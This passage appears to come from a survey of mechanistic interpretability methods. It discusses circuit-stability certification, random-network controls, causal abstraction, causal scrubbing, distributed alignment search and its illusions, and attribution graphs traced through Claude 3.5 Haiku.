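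For image models, the researchers used $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.6$, which gives $r = 1$. One change could lower a component's share from 95% to 55%, which is still a majority, but the method would now abstain and leave the component out. The proof therefore guarantees that the majority for a certified component won't reverse. It doesn't quite guarantee an identical circuit, although the paper describes the result that way.

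For language tasks, $r$ reached 59 with a dataset of 100 prompts. This required deleting an average of 99% of the prompts in each run, which would leave more than a third of the runs with none. The guarantee also covers replacing 59 of the prompts with unrelated text. This stability is not necessarily good, since a search that ignored its data would be perfectly stable. In the method's favour, the certified circuits still reached 100% accuracy on new prompts from the original three tasks, with 38–75% fewer connections than the best ordinary EAP-IG circuits.

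The image results need more caution. The researchers tested each circuit only on images of the class it was meant to detect, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score perfectly on crocodiles. On one set of unusually difficult images, the certified circuits averaged 94% accuracy while the full model got 7%. These circuits may be better detectors than the full model, but they are a poor account of how it handles those images.

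The extra computing time is modest. In the image tests, 1,000 runs took about 2.4 times as long as one, because the program calculated each image's scores once and reused them. Anani and colleagues describe deleting data as the larger drawback, because it can leave too little for the search when the dataset is small.

### Trying the method on a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of its brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because a standard analysis had not corrected for testing so many places at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for checking interpretability methods in a similar way, by running the full analysis on a network with random weights and seeing whether it still produces an explanation.

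In one demonstration, a simple classifier trained on the activations of a random language model could predict whether film reviews were positive. The model had learned nothing about films, but its activations carried information about the words in the reviews, as the activations of random transformers did in the tests of sparse autoencoders.

Comparing a discovered circuit with random circuits from the same trained model shows whether the search did better than chance. Running the search on a network with random weights shows whether it would return a convincing circuit even when there was nothing to find. Researchers can also use milder controls. Resetting a single block shows whether the result depends on that block, shuffling the labels shows whether it depends on the task, and testing a partly trained model shows whether it depends on the later stages of training.

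Such controls don't need many randomised networks. If the trained network gives a stronger result than all $B$ of them, the p-value can be as low as $1/(B+1)$, so 20 are enough to get below 0.05. But passing the test doesn't show that a circuit is unique, since all 85 XOR circuits came from a single trained network.

### One mechanism or several

The searches may have produced many descriptions of one mechanism, or the model may have no single mechanism for the task.

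The copying results fit the first reading fairly well. The circuits shared a core that accounted for nearly all of their performance, and it contained the previous-token and induction heads expected from earlier research. Removing a circuit from the full model also reduced the model's accuracy to 0% in 69 of the 75 cases and to less than 0.5% in the rest. If the model had a second, completely separate mechanism for copying, that mechanism should have kept working.

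Several routes could still connect the shared parts. When two routes are each sufficient, ACDC keeps only one, and small changes in the prompts can determine which. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* acknowledges that its data don't show how much of the variation comes from redundancy in the model and how much from noise in the search. A direct test would be to remove several alternative circuits, separately and together, and compare the damage.

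The second reading is more plausible when the wording changes. GPT-2 small seems to use different signals in the IOI task depending on which name comes first, and its agreement circuits differ sharply between groups of templates. People may count these prompts as one task even though the model handles them in several ways. The answer could also differ between behaviours, so the copying results don't settle the question for IOI.

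For some purposes, having several circuits may not matter. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or steer a model could likewise accept several circuits, provided they give the same results on the cases of interest. But claiming to have found the algorithm that the model uses requires evidence against the alternatives.

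### What a report should state

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a definition that makes the necessary disclosures clearer. Let $q$ be a question about the network, such as what it would output if a certain head were ablated. The error of an explanation $e$ is

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[D\big(q(\text{network}),\, e(q)\big)\right]$$

where $\mu$ is the range of questions, $D$ measures the difference between two answers, and $e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation predicts. The explanation is identifiable if only one of the permitted candidates has the lowest error.

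If an explanation passes every test perfectly, using fewer tests can't rule out any alternatives, because every other explanation that passed the full set also passes the smaller one. Restricting which explanations are allowed can rule some out, for example by accepting only the smallest circuit. The uniqueness then depends partly on the assumption that the model uses the smallest circuit, and the report should state that assumption.

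*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends stating the behaviour and inputs studied, the candidates allowed, the measure of error, and how much error remains. If several circuits fit, researchers should report the whole group instead of picking one. The studies of repeated searches suggest some further details:

- how many times the researchers ran the search, and which connections recurred. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* advises at least three runs, and five for models with a billion parameters or more.
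- whether the score is for the selected connections or for everything their source components send
- how well a circuit found with one wording or kind of input works on the others
- what share of reasonable settings leads to the same claim, and how many settings produced no usable circuit
- how the result compares with random circuits of the same size and with a random network

Only the fourth of these needs many searches. Researchers who can't run that many can still list the settings they used and limit their claim to those settings.

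## Testing what a component computes

A circuit shows only which parts of a network matter, even if it turns up in every search. An explanation also has to state what those parts compute. For example, Wang and colleagues patched in outputs of GPT-2 small's S-inhibition heads with the position of the repeated name reversed. This changed the answer, so they concluded that the heads mainly carry that position. Other researchers have turned this kind of test into a general method, in which they write the explanation as a small algorithm, intervene on both the algorithm and the network, and check whether the two respond alike.

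### Swapping a variable and an activation

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. One possibility is that the network first computes $S = x + y$, stores the result at some location $L$, and then adds $z$.

To test this, we run the algorithm on (1, 2, 3) but replace $S$ with its value on (4, 5, 6), which gives 9 + 3 = 12. We then run the network on (1, 2, 3) and patch in the activation at $L$ from (4, 5, 6). If the guess is right, the network should also output 12. An output of 6 would mean that $L$ doesn't matter, 9 would suggest that it carries only $x$, and 15 would suggest that it carries the whole sum.

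One swap proves little, so the definition covers all of them. Let $C$ be the algorithm and $N$ the network. The match is perfect if

$$C^{\,S \leftarrow a'}(a) = N^{\,L \leftarrow a'}(a) \quad \text{for all inputs } a \text{ and } a'$$

and if the same holds for the algorithm's other variables. The algorithm is then a causal abstraction of the network. With single-digit numbers there are a million pairs of inputs to check for $S$ alone. This is a much stricter test than training a classifier to read $x + y$ from the activation, because a classifier can succeed even if the network never uses that information.

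Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the network gives the same output as the algorithm. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) measures faithfulness this way.

Geiger and colleagues tried the method on two language models that had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences were full of words such as "every", "no" and "not". One model, based on BERT, got 88% right and partly matched the tree-shaped algorithm that the researchers had used to label the data. The other got 46% right and showed no such structure.

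Even a perfect match doesn't show that $L$ stores the sum $x + y$. If $L$ stores $x$ and $y$ separately and a later layer adds them, the patched network still outputs 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

### Causal scrubbing

A swap like this is meant to change the output in a predictable way. Causal scrubbing, which the research organisation Redwood Research introduced in 2022, makes changes that should leave the output the same. Its *Causal Scrubbing* starts from the idea that any explanation implies which activations can be replaced without affecting the model's behaviour. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, presents the method as an algorithm for scoring claims about what information each part of a model holds and how the model combines it.

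For the adding network, a scrubbed run on (1, 2, 3) would work like this:

1. At $L$, use the activation from a random input whose first two numbers also add up to 3, such as (0, 3, 8).
2. Where the network is supposed to store $z$, use the activation from a random input that also ends in 3, such as (7, 7, 3).
3. Everywhere else, use activations from unrelated inputs.

The output should still be 6. If $L$ also carried $z$ and later layers used it, the 8 would affect the output and the explanation would fail. For an algorithm with more steps, researchers repeat the procedure for the inputs to each variable.

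Researchers often express the result as the share of the model's loss recovered, where 0% is the loss when the model's outputs come from unrelated inputs. As with circuit scores, the average can be near 100% even when there are large errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The blog post *interpretability science* mentions this kind of cancellation and asks how to interpret a single number with nothing to compare it to.

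Scrubbing also favors vague explanations. The claim that $L$ depends on $x$ and $y$ allows fewer replacements than the claim that $L$ holds their sum. The claim that every part depends on the whole input allows none that could change anything, so it gets a perfect score without explaining anything. Scrubbing can refute an explanation that leaves out information the model uses, but it doesn't reward a more specific one. Researchers therefore have to compare how detailed two explanations are as well as their scores.

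### Learning where a variable is

Both tests require researchers to know where the network stores each variable, and the variable may not line up with individual neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem with a network that computes whether two inputs, $p$ and $q$, are both 1. It has two hidden neurons:

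$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q$$

The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. The hypothesis that $h_1$ holds $p$ and $h_2$ holds $q$ fails a patching test. When we run the network on $p = 0$, $q = 1$ and patch in $h_1$ from the run where both inputs are 1, the total is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false". If the hypothesis were correct, the patch would change $p$ to 1, and the network would output "true" because $q$ is already 1.

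The guess fails only because the hidden layer is a rotated copy of the inputs. If we rotate it back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate is $p$. Swapping that coordinate and restoring the rotation gives hidden values of 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, and the network outputs "true".

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation. Let $h_b$ be the activation on the input being run, $h_s$ the activation on the input that supplies the patch, and $R$ the rotation. The matrix $D$ selects the first $k$ rotated coordinates. The patched activation is

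$$h' = R^{-1}\big((I - D)\,R\,h_b + D\,R\,h_s\big)$$

so only a $k$-dimensional subspace changes. Training then looks for the rotation that makes the network agree with the algorithm:

$$\min_R\ -\sum_{b,\,s} \log p_N\!\left(y^*_{b,s} \,\middle|\, b,\ h \leftarrow h'\right)$$

where $y^*_{b,s}$ is the algorithm's answer after the corresponding swap. The network's weights stay fixed, and the researchers choose the layer and $k$ in advance.

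The main experiment used a small network that takes four objects as input and outputs whether the first pair and the second pair have the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two answers. In the first hidden layer, DAS found a rotation with 100% interchange accuracy, while the best group of neurons found by search reached 60%. Guessing would give about 50%. These results are the best of three runs, measured on the data used to learn the rotation, so they are somewhat inflated. In the third layer, accuracy was close to chance.

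Geiger and colleagues also checked whether the subspace for an equality just stored the objects. They searched inside it for a smaller subspace holding the first object's identity and found none, with an accuracy of about 51%. In a BERT model, a subspace seemed to hold whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal", with 100% accuracy, but it split almost perfectly into parts for the two words. Searching inside the subspace resolved whether it stored a relation or the two words, the same ambiguity as between a stored sum and two stored numbers.

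A method that learns where to patch, such as DAS, might also find structure in a network that has learned nothing. DAS did no better than chance on random networks with small hidden layers, but its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, because there was more random structure to search through. A DAS result on a large model therefore needs to be compared with one on a random network of the same size.

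### A patch that opens a dormant pathway

DAS replaces only part of an activation, which creates a combination of the two runs that may never occur without patching. Makelov and colleagues, who had linked such patches to fact editing, showed how this can make a subspace look important when the model doesn't use it.

Suppose a component has two neurons. The first is 1 on one kind of prompt and −1 on the other, but no later layer reads it, so it is disconnected. The second is always 0, but later layers would respond if it changed, so it is dormant. The activations on the two prompts are $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (-1, 0)$. Now patch from $a$ into $b$ along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$:

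$$b + \big((a - b)\cdot v\big)\,v = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

Patching along the diagonal between the two neurons changes the second neuron from 0 to 1, which changes the output. This happens because the first neuron differs between the prompts and the second affects the output. Patching either neuron alone, or both in full, leaves the output unchanged. DAS searches for any direction that produces the desired output, so it can find the diagonal.

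MLP blocks provide plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, each block has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the neurons' activation space are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues used DAS on the IOI task to find directions that carry the order of the names. One was in the MLP block of layer 8, which the earlier circuit study had found unimportant. Another was in the residual stream just after that layer. In each case they also removed the disconnected part of the direction and, separately, patched the whole activation:

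| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A fall of more than 100% means the model now prefers the wrong name on average. The residual stream direction passes both checks, although "disconnected" is only approximate there and means that the name mover heads' queries don't read it. The MLP direction fails both. The researchers found a stronger direction of this kind even after replacing the MLP block's weights with random ones, so the effect can't depend on what the block had learned.

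The same numbers in the two-neuron example can also be described as two directions, $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, that both carry the feature and whose effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such a pair in the MLP block. They consider it unlikely because, by their argument, a similar direction should exist in every MLP block between two communicating parts of a circuit, and it would be surprising if all those blocks contained meaningful signals that happened to cancel. They recommend searching in the residual stream, where no earlier component can send information around the patch, and using other tests of a direction besides its effect on the output.

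### Is it an illusion?

The developers of DAS disagreed with this interpretation, arguing in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) that a direction with a large disconnected part can be a good one. Activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, and a learned direction will often include some of that variation.

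The main example is a toy network from the original paper. For an input $x$, its three hidden neurons have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second neuron plus the third, which equals $x$. The third neuron seems to determine the output. Patching its value from the run on $x = 5$ into the run on $x = 1$ gives hidden values of $(1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5. Patching along the diagonal of the first two neurons instead gives $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is again 5.

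Wu and colleagues then removed the disconnected part of the third neuron's direction. Patching with the remaining vector, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, gives an output of only 1.8, so by this test even the "right" neuron would count as an illusion.

The output of 1.8, however, depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. The original test patches the subspace that the vector spans, which means rescaling the vector to length 1, and the output is then 5. But the illusory direction also passes the original test, because the toy network has only one output and every direction that affects it leaves the same line once the disconnected part is removed. The example therefore can't show whether the test rejects good directions or detects bad ones. Makelov and colleagues had already called the distinction between good and illusory directions artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden layer makes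 the diagonal play the role of the third neuron. They object to doing the same in a transformer because the rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

The reply's objection to the IOI evidence is stronger. The MLP direction changed the answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues count as a failure to find anything. The fall in the logit difference can exaggerate a small effect. For example, a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the logit difference without changing the answer. The original paper had defended using the logit difference, arguing that circuits often spread a signal over several components, so one component can matter without changing the answer by itself.

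Wu and colleagues also criticise the factual recall experiments for using a separately learned direction for each pair of facts. Each direction only has to produce one particular answer, so it may not work for other facts. This criticism doesn't apply to the IOI directions, which the original authors tested with new names and sentence templates.

On the IOI task, the MLP direction fails by both sides' standards, and the direction in the residual stream passes. The reply's own search in the residual stream reached about 70% accuracy. The two sides mostly disagree about what to conclude when patching a direction does change the output. Such a result supports the claim that the model *can* respond to a change in that direction, but researchers need other evidence to claim that the model normally uses it. For the MLP direction, the lack of any useful effect from patching the whole MLP block is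 good evidence against that second claim. But, as the reply correctly argues, a large disconnected part doesn't by itself make a direction misleading.

### Can any algorithm match any network?

DAS uses a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. In principle, researchers could transform the activation with any reversible function, swap some of the new coordinates and transform it back. There is a reason to want this, since some features may not lie along straight directions. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the function, any algorithm for a task can match any network that does the task. Their proof has five premises:

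- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- At every layer, some activation produces each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the function can work as a huge lookup table. Because each input leaves a distinct activation, the function can map each activation to whatever values the algorithm's variables should have for that input. After a swap, it can output an activation that makes the network produce the algorithm's answer. The match then depends on the function rather than on how the network does the task.

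The second and third premises are the most debatable. Sutter and colleagues prove that randomly initialised transformers almost surely satisfy the second if their numbers have unlimited precision. The third can fail in theory when the vocabulary is large, though in practice models seem able to produce nearly every output.

The proof only shows that a matching function exists, and researchers might never find it from limited data. The team therefore trained flexible reversible networks to find one. In Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, they tested a two-step algorithm for the IOI task, which works out the order of the names and then chooses one. Interchange accuracy was close to 100% even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. These models don't meet the fifth premise, so the experiment covers a case that the proof doesn't.

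Linear functions gave a more believable result. In the 410-million-parameter model, their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task and came close to 100% only at the end of training. But it was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear function may learn part of the task itself.

The choice of function can also change where a variable seems to be. On the task with two pairs of objects, linear functions gave a much weaker match to the algorithm in the third layer than in the first, as in the original DAS experiment. With the more flexible functions, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. The third layer therefore still contained the information, but not in a form that a rotation could isolate.

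Sutter and colleagues discuss several ways to restrict the function. Researchers who have reason to believe that a feature is linear can allow only linear functions. Otherwise, they can report how accuracy rises with the function's complexity, or measure how well the function can memorise arbitrary labels, as researchers already do with classifiers trained on activations. None of these gives a principled cutoff between functions so simple that they may miss real structure and functions so complex that they may create structure the network lacks, which is the dilemma in the paper's title.

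A more practical check is to test the functions on new data. The flexible functions failed when the test prompts used names that were missing from the training prompts, which suggests that they had partly memorised names rather than found a general variable. The proof doesn't guarantee that a matching function will work on new inputs, so a match that holds for new names and wording is much better evidence than a match on familiar ones.

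### Activations the model never produces

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines a more general problem behind the dormant pathway, which is that patching can create activations that the model never reaches on a real input. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin. The disc contains both $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, but patching the second neuron's value from $(0, 1)$ into $(1, 0)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside it. The paper proves that enough patches of this kind will produce activations outside any region except a box whose sides line up with the neurons' axes.

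They found the same thing in practice with DAS, with sparse autoencoders, and with patches that add the average difference between two groups of activations. In each case, the patched activations differed from natural ones more than natural ones differed from each other. This doesn't mean the conclusions were wrong. In the toy network above, patching the third neuron gives $(1, 0, 5)$, which no input produces, but the only unusual value is in a neuron that nothing reads. Grant and colleagues would call this difference harmless to a claim about the output. The diagonal patch gives $(3, 2, 1)$, in which a neuron that is normally always 0 determines the output, a kind of difference they call pernicious.

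Their own example of a pernicious patch uses two classes, A and B, and a neuron that computes

$$\max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The neuron is 0 on every natural input of either class. Adding the average difference between the classes changes one B activation from $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ to $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. The neuron's value rises to 0.5, and the network answers A. For this input, the network reached its answer through a neuron that never fires on a real A, even though the patch appears to confirm that the added difference is what makes an input an A. When the researchers moved the patched activation to the nearest mixture of real A activations, the neuron switched off and the network no longer answered A.

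Such a patch may also seem harmless on the prompts tested but cause a different error on others. In an extended version of the example, the patched network still gives A in some contexts but switches to a third class in others, even though those contexts alone would not have caused that answer. It is impossible to test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing a range of them and reporting how far the patched activations are from natural ones.

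They also tried to reduce the distance by changing how DAS learns. When a patch should produce a certain combination of variable values, they averaged the natural activations that have those values and penalised the patched activation's distance from that average. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering the interchange accuracy.

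On artificial data, they compared ordinary DAS with a version that used only the new objective. The new version reduced a measure of the distance between patched and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99% for both. It also worked better on groups of classes that it had not been trained on. Across these runs, larger distances during training were associated with lower accuracy on those groups. The artificial data had only two relevant dimensions, so the benefit may be smaller in a language model. A dormant pathway could also still open at a smaller distance, because even a slight change can switch on a neuron that is normally silent.

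## Tracing features through large language models

The tests described so far start from a task researchers have chosen, usually with prompts written to a template. Someone studying a large model often has only one prompt and one answer, and wants to know which steps led from the prompt to the answer. Patching whole heads rarely explains this, because a head in a large model can contribute to many behaviours. There may also be no matched prompt to patch from.

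In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from finer units, the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on the residual stream and on the outputs of attention layers and MLP blocks, estimated each feature's effect with gradients, and kept the features with the largest effects. They also kept each SAE's reconstruction error in the circuit as a separate unit. In one experiment, they trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. After they ablated the features in the classifier's circuit that seemed to concern gender, the classifier relied on gender much less.

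When a circuit is built from SAE features, the connection between a feature before an MLP block and one after it changes from prompt to prompt in ways that the circuit doesn't explain. The earlier feature can affect the later one through thousands of neurons, and each neuron's response depends on the rest of its input. Later work avoids this problem by replacing the MLP block.

### Replacing the MLP blocks

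A transcoder reads an MLP block's input and learns to predict the block's output as a sum of a few features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version called a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

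Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ is the list of feature activations, and $\hat y^\ell$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU leaves values above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. CLT features can write to several layers, which makes circuits shorter. If a model strengthens the same signal in five successive layers, ordinary transcoders may need a chain of five similar features, but a CLT can use one.

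Training minimises

$$L = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat y^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\left(c\, \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

where $y^\ell$ is the real MLP output. The tanh function levels off at 1, so making a strongly active feature even stronger adds almost nothing to the penalty. The second term therefore comes close to counting the active features.

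The team trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small production model at the time. The largest CLTs had 10 million features for the research model and 30 million for Haiku. Substituting a CLT for all the MLP blocks produces what the researchers call a replacement model. For the research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers tested only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest tokens. Even so, a replacement that predicts a different token half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer.

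Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local* replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model, measure the CLT's error at every layer and token position, and add these errors back as fixed values. They also freeze the attention patterns and the numbers by which normalisation divides the residual stream. The local replacement model then matches every output of the original exactly on that prompt. This match is not evidence for the features, because it is guaranteed even if they capture nothing. In that case, the errors would supply the whole MLP output.

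### From a prompt to a graph

With attention and normalisation frozen, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's own threshold. The total input to a feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model, which researchers can draw as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the errors and the most likely output tokens. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

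$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation, $h_t$ is the target's total input before the threshold, and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every linear route between them. Some routes stay in the residual stream at one position, and others pass through attention heads that copy information between positions.

For example, suppose that a feature promoting "Austin" receives 2.0 from a Texas feature, 1.2 from a feature for capitals and 0.3 from an error node. Its total input is 3.5, and the Texas feature supplies 57% of that. If the threshold is 2.5, removing either the Texas feature or the capitals feature switches the "Austin" feature off. The edges correctly show how much each source contributes to the input, but they don't measure the effect of removing a source.

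To make a graph, the researchers proceed as follows:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and save the attention patterns, normalisation values, feature activations and errors.
2. Start at an output token and run a backward pass with the gradient blocked at the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation. This gives the edges into that token from every earlier node.
3. Do the same for the active features.
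4. Prune the graph.
5. Group features with similar roles, and label the groups.

Like attribution patching, the second step uses gradients, but here the gradient gives the exact direct effect because the blocked version of the model is linear.

About a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, the researchers first take the size of each edge, ignoring its sign, and rescale the edges so that those into each node add up to 1. If $A$ now stands for the table of rescaled edges, the influence of every node on every other, along routes of any length, is

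$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Pruning the graph keeps only the nodes with the most influence on the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses 20% of the explained behaviour. The 20% is calculated from the graph, so it is not comparable to the faithfulness scores of the IOI circuit, which come from running the circuit with everything else ablated.

A pruned graph often still contains hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. To make it readable, the researchers sort related features by hand into groups called supernodes. For example, they might group three features for the word "digital" in different contexts if only the word's first letter matters for the prompt. They also tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. The simple diagrams in the papers therefore depend on a person's judgement of which differences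 matter.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku gets to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

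The graph contained both a two-step route and a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. In the two-step route, Dallas features activated Texas features, and the word "capital" activated features that promote the name of some capital. The Texas and capital features together activated features that promote "Austin".

The researchers then tested the graph on the original model. With the labels and groups already fixed, they inhibited one group of features at a time by setting the activations to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "Austin" features but hardly affected those that promote capitals in general, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the ones that promote capitals and left the Texas features mostly unchanged. When they inhibited the features that promote capitals, the model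 no longer answered with a capital.

In the most persuasive test, the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California. They found the California features by tracing the same question about Oakland, then activated them on the Dallas prompt while inhibiting the Texas features. The model answered "Sacramento". Random damage would be very unlikely to produce that city, and memorising "Dallas, Austin" would not produce it. The result is good evidence that the model can look up a capital from an intermediate representation of the state. It doesn't show how much the two-step route contributes to the normal answer compared with the direct one. The researchers also had to activate replacements that were not US states more strongly, so the mechanism may be less general than a lookup of any region's capital.

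In another example, the model completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features and activated one for "green" taken from another poem. This changed the probability of the final word only when they did so at the line break, which makes it much more likely that the model selects a rhyme there. However, they found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. The CLT may have missed them in the others, or the model may not always choose a rhyme in advance.

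### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues also traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph has parallel routes, one for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. The routes combine near the output, where features for a sum ending in 5 and a sum of about 92 together favour 95.

Between the inputs and the sums are features that respond to particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. A short argument shows why the network needs this step. Suppose that a feature's input is $u(x) + v(y)$, a contribution from each of the two numbers. Then

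$$\big[u(1) + v(4)\big] + \big[u(2) + v(3)\big] = \big[u(1) + v(3)\big] + \big[u(2) + v(4)\big]$$

Suppose a feature for "the sum is 5" adds a contribution from each number and activates when the total exceeds a threshold. It should activate for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both of those totals must exceed the threshold. The pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so at least one of their totals must exceed it too, and the feature would wrongly activate for that pair. A general feature for the sum therefore can't take its input directly from the two numbers. It needs intermediate features that each cover only some combinations.

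Interventions showed that the routes are fairly separate. When the researchers inhibited the features for a last digit of 6, the last-digit route weakened, but the features for the approximate sum stayed mostly the same. The model then confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same logic, inhibiting the features for 9 should give a last digit of 2, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. The graph didn't predict exactly what would happen when a route was disrupted.

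### Where the method fails

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate depends on what a researcher finds satisfying, but it is a good reason not to treat the Dallas graph as typical.

A graph shows what an attention head copied from one position to another, but not why it attended there, which is the method's largest omission. When the research model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph showed clear routes to the answer from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but little influence from "National". The researchers suspect that "National" mainly affects where heads attend, which the method freezes. Freezing attention would also hide the central step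 of an induction circuit, in which a previous-token head changes the keys that a later head matches.

Features also have to be good units. In a graph of how the research model recalls Michael Jordan's sport, one feature in the group for Jordan responds more strongly to the word "synergy". Ameisen and colleagues included it because it helped on this prompt, which is reasonable if the claim is only about this prompt. A mistaken label is more serious because it makes the explanation wrong even if every edge in the graph is right.

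The team has also tried to get beyond single prompts. The product of one feature's output vectors and another's input vector gives a fixed weight between them, but with millions of features sharing the residual stream, many of the largest weights connect features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the weight $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$ by how active $i$ is when $j$ is active:

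$$V_{ij}^{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

For a feature that promotes the names of games, this removed many unrelated connections from the top of the list. But it also moved some extremely small weights to the top because the features they connect often occur together. It handles inhibition badly too, since a feature that successfully suppresses another is seldom active at the same time.

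### Whether the replacement computes as the original does

A replacement model that exactly matches the original model's output on one prompt may still compute it differently. Suppose two properties, $p$ and $q$, always occur together in the training text, and the original model's MLP block uses $p$ but the transcoder learns a feature that responds to $q$. Their outputs agree on all the training text, but the graph shows a route from $q$ that the original model doesn't use.

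Watching other features during an intervention may not reveal this mistake. If a researcher suppresses whatever supplies $q$, the transcoder's feature switches off, as the graph predicts, but the real MLP block still receives $p$ and its output doesn't change. The researcher can detect the mistake only by checking how the original model behaves after the intervention.

Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model mechanistically faithful if it responds to changes as the original does. In their experiments, the two usually agreed qualitatively, with some deviations. Some of that agreement is guaranteed, because their interventions hold the MLP outputs fixed over a range of layers, so direct effects on features inside that range have to match the graph. Beyond that range, the original model runs normally, and other mechanisms can outweigh the predicted effect. A multi-step path in the graph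 may not exist in the original model. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer, such as the switch from Austin to Sacramento. But the methods paper's experiments froze the attention patterns, so even these tests leave out any effect that an intervention would normally have on where heads attend.

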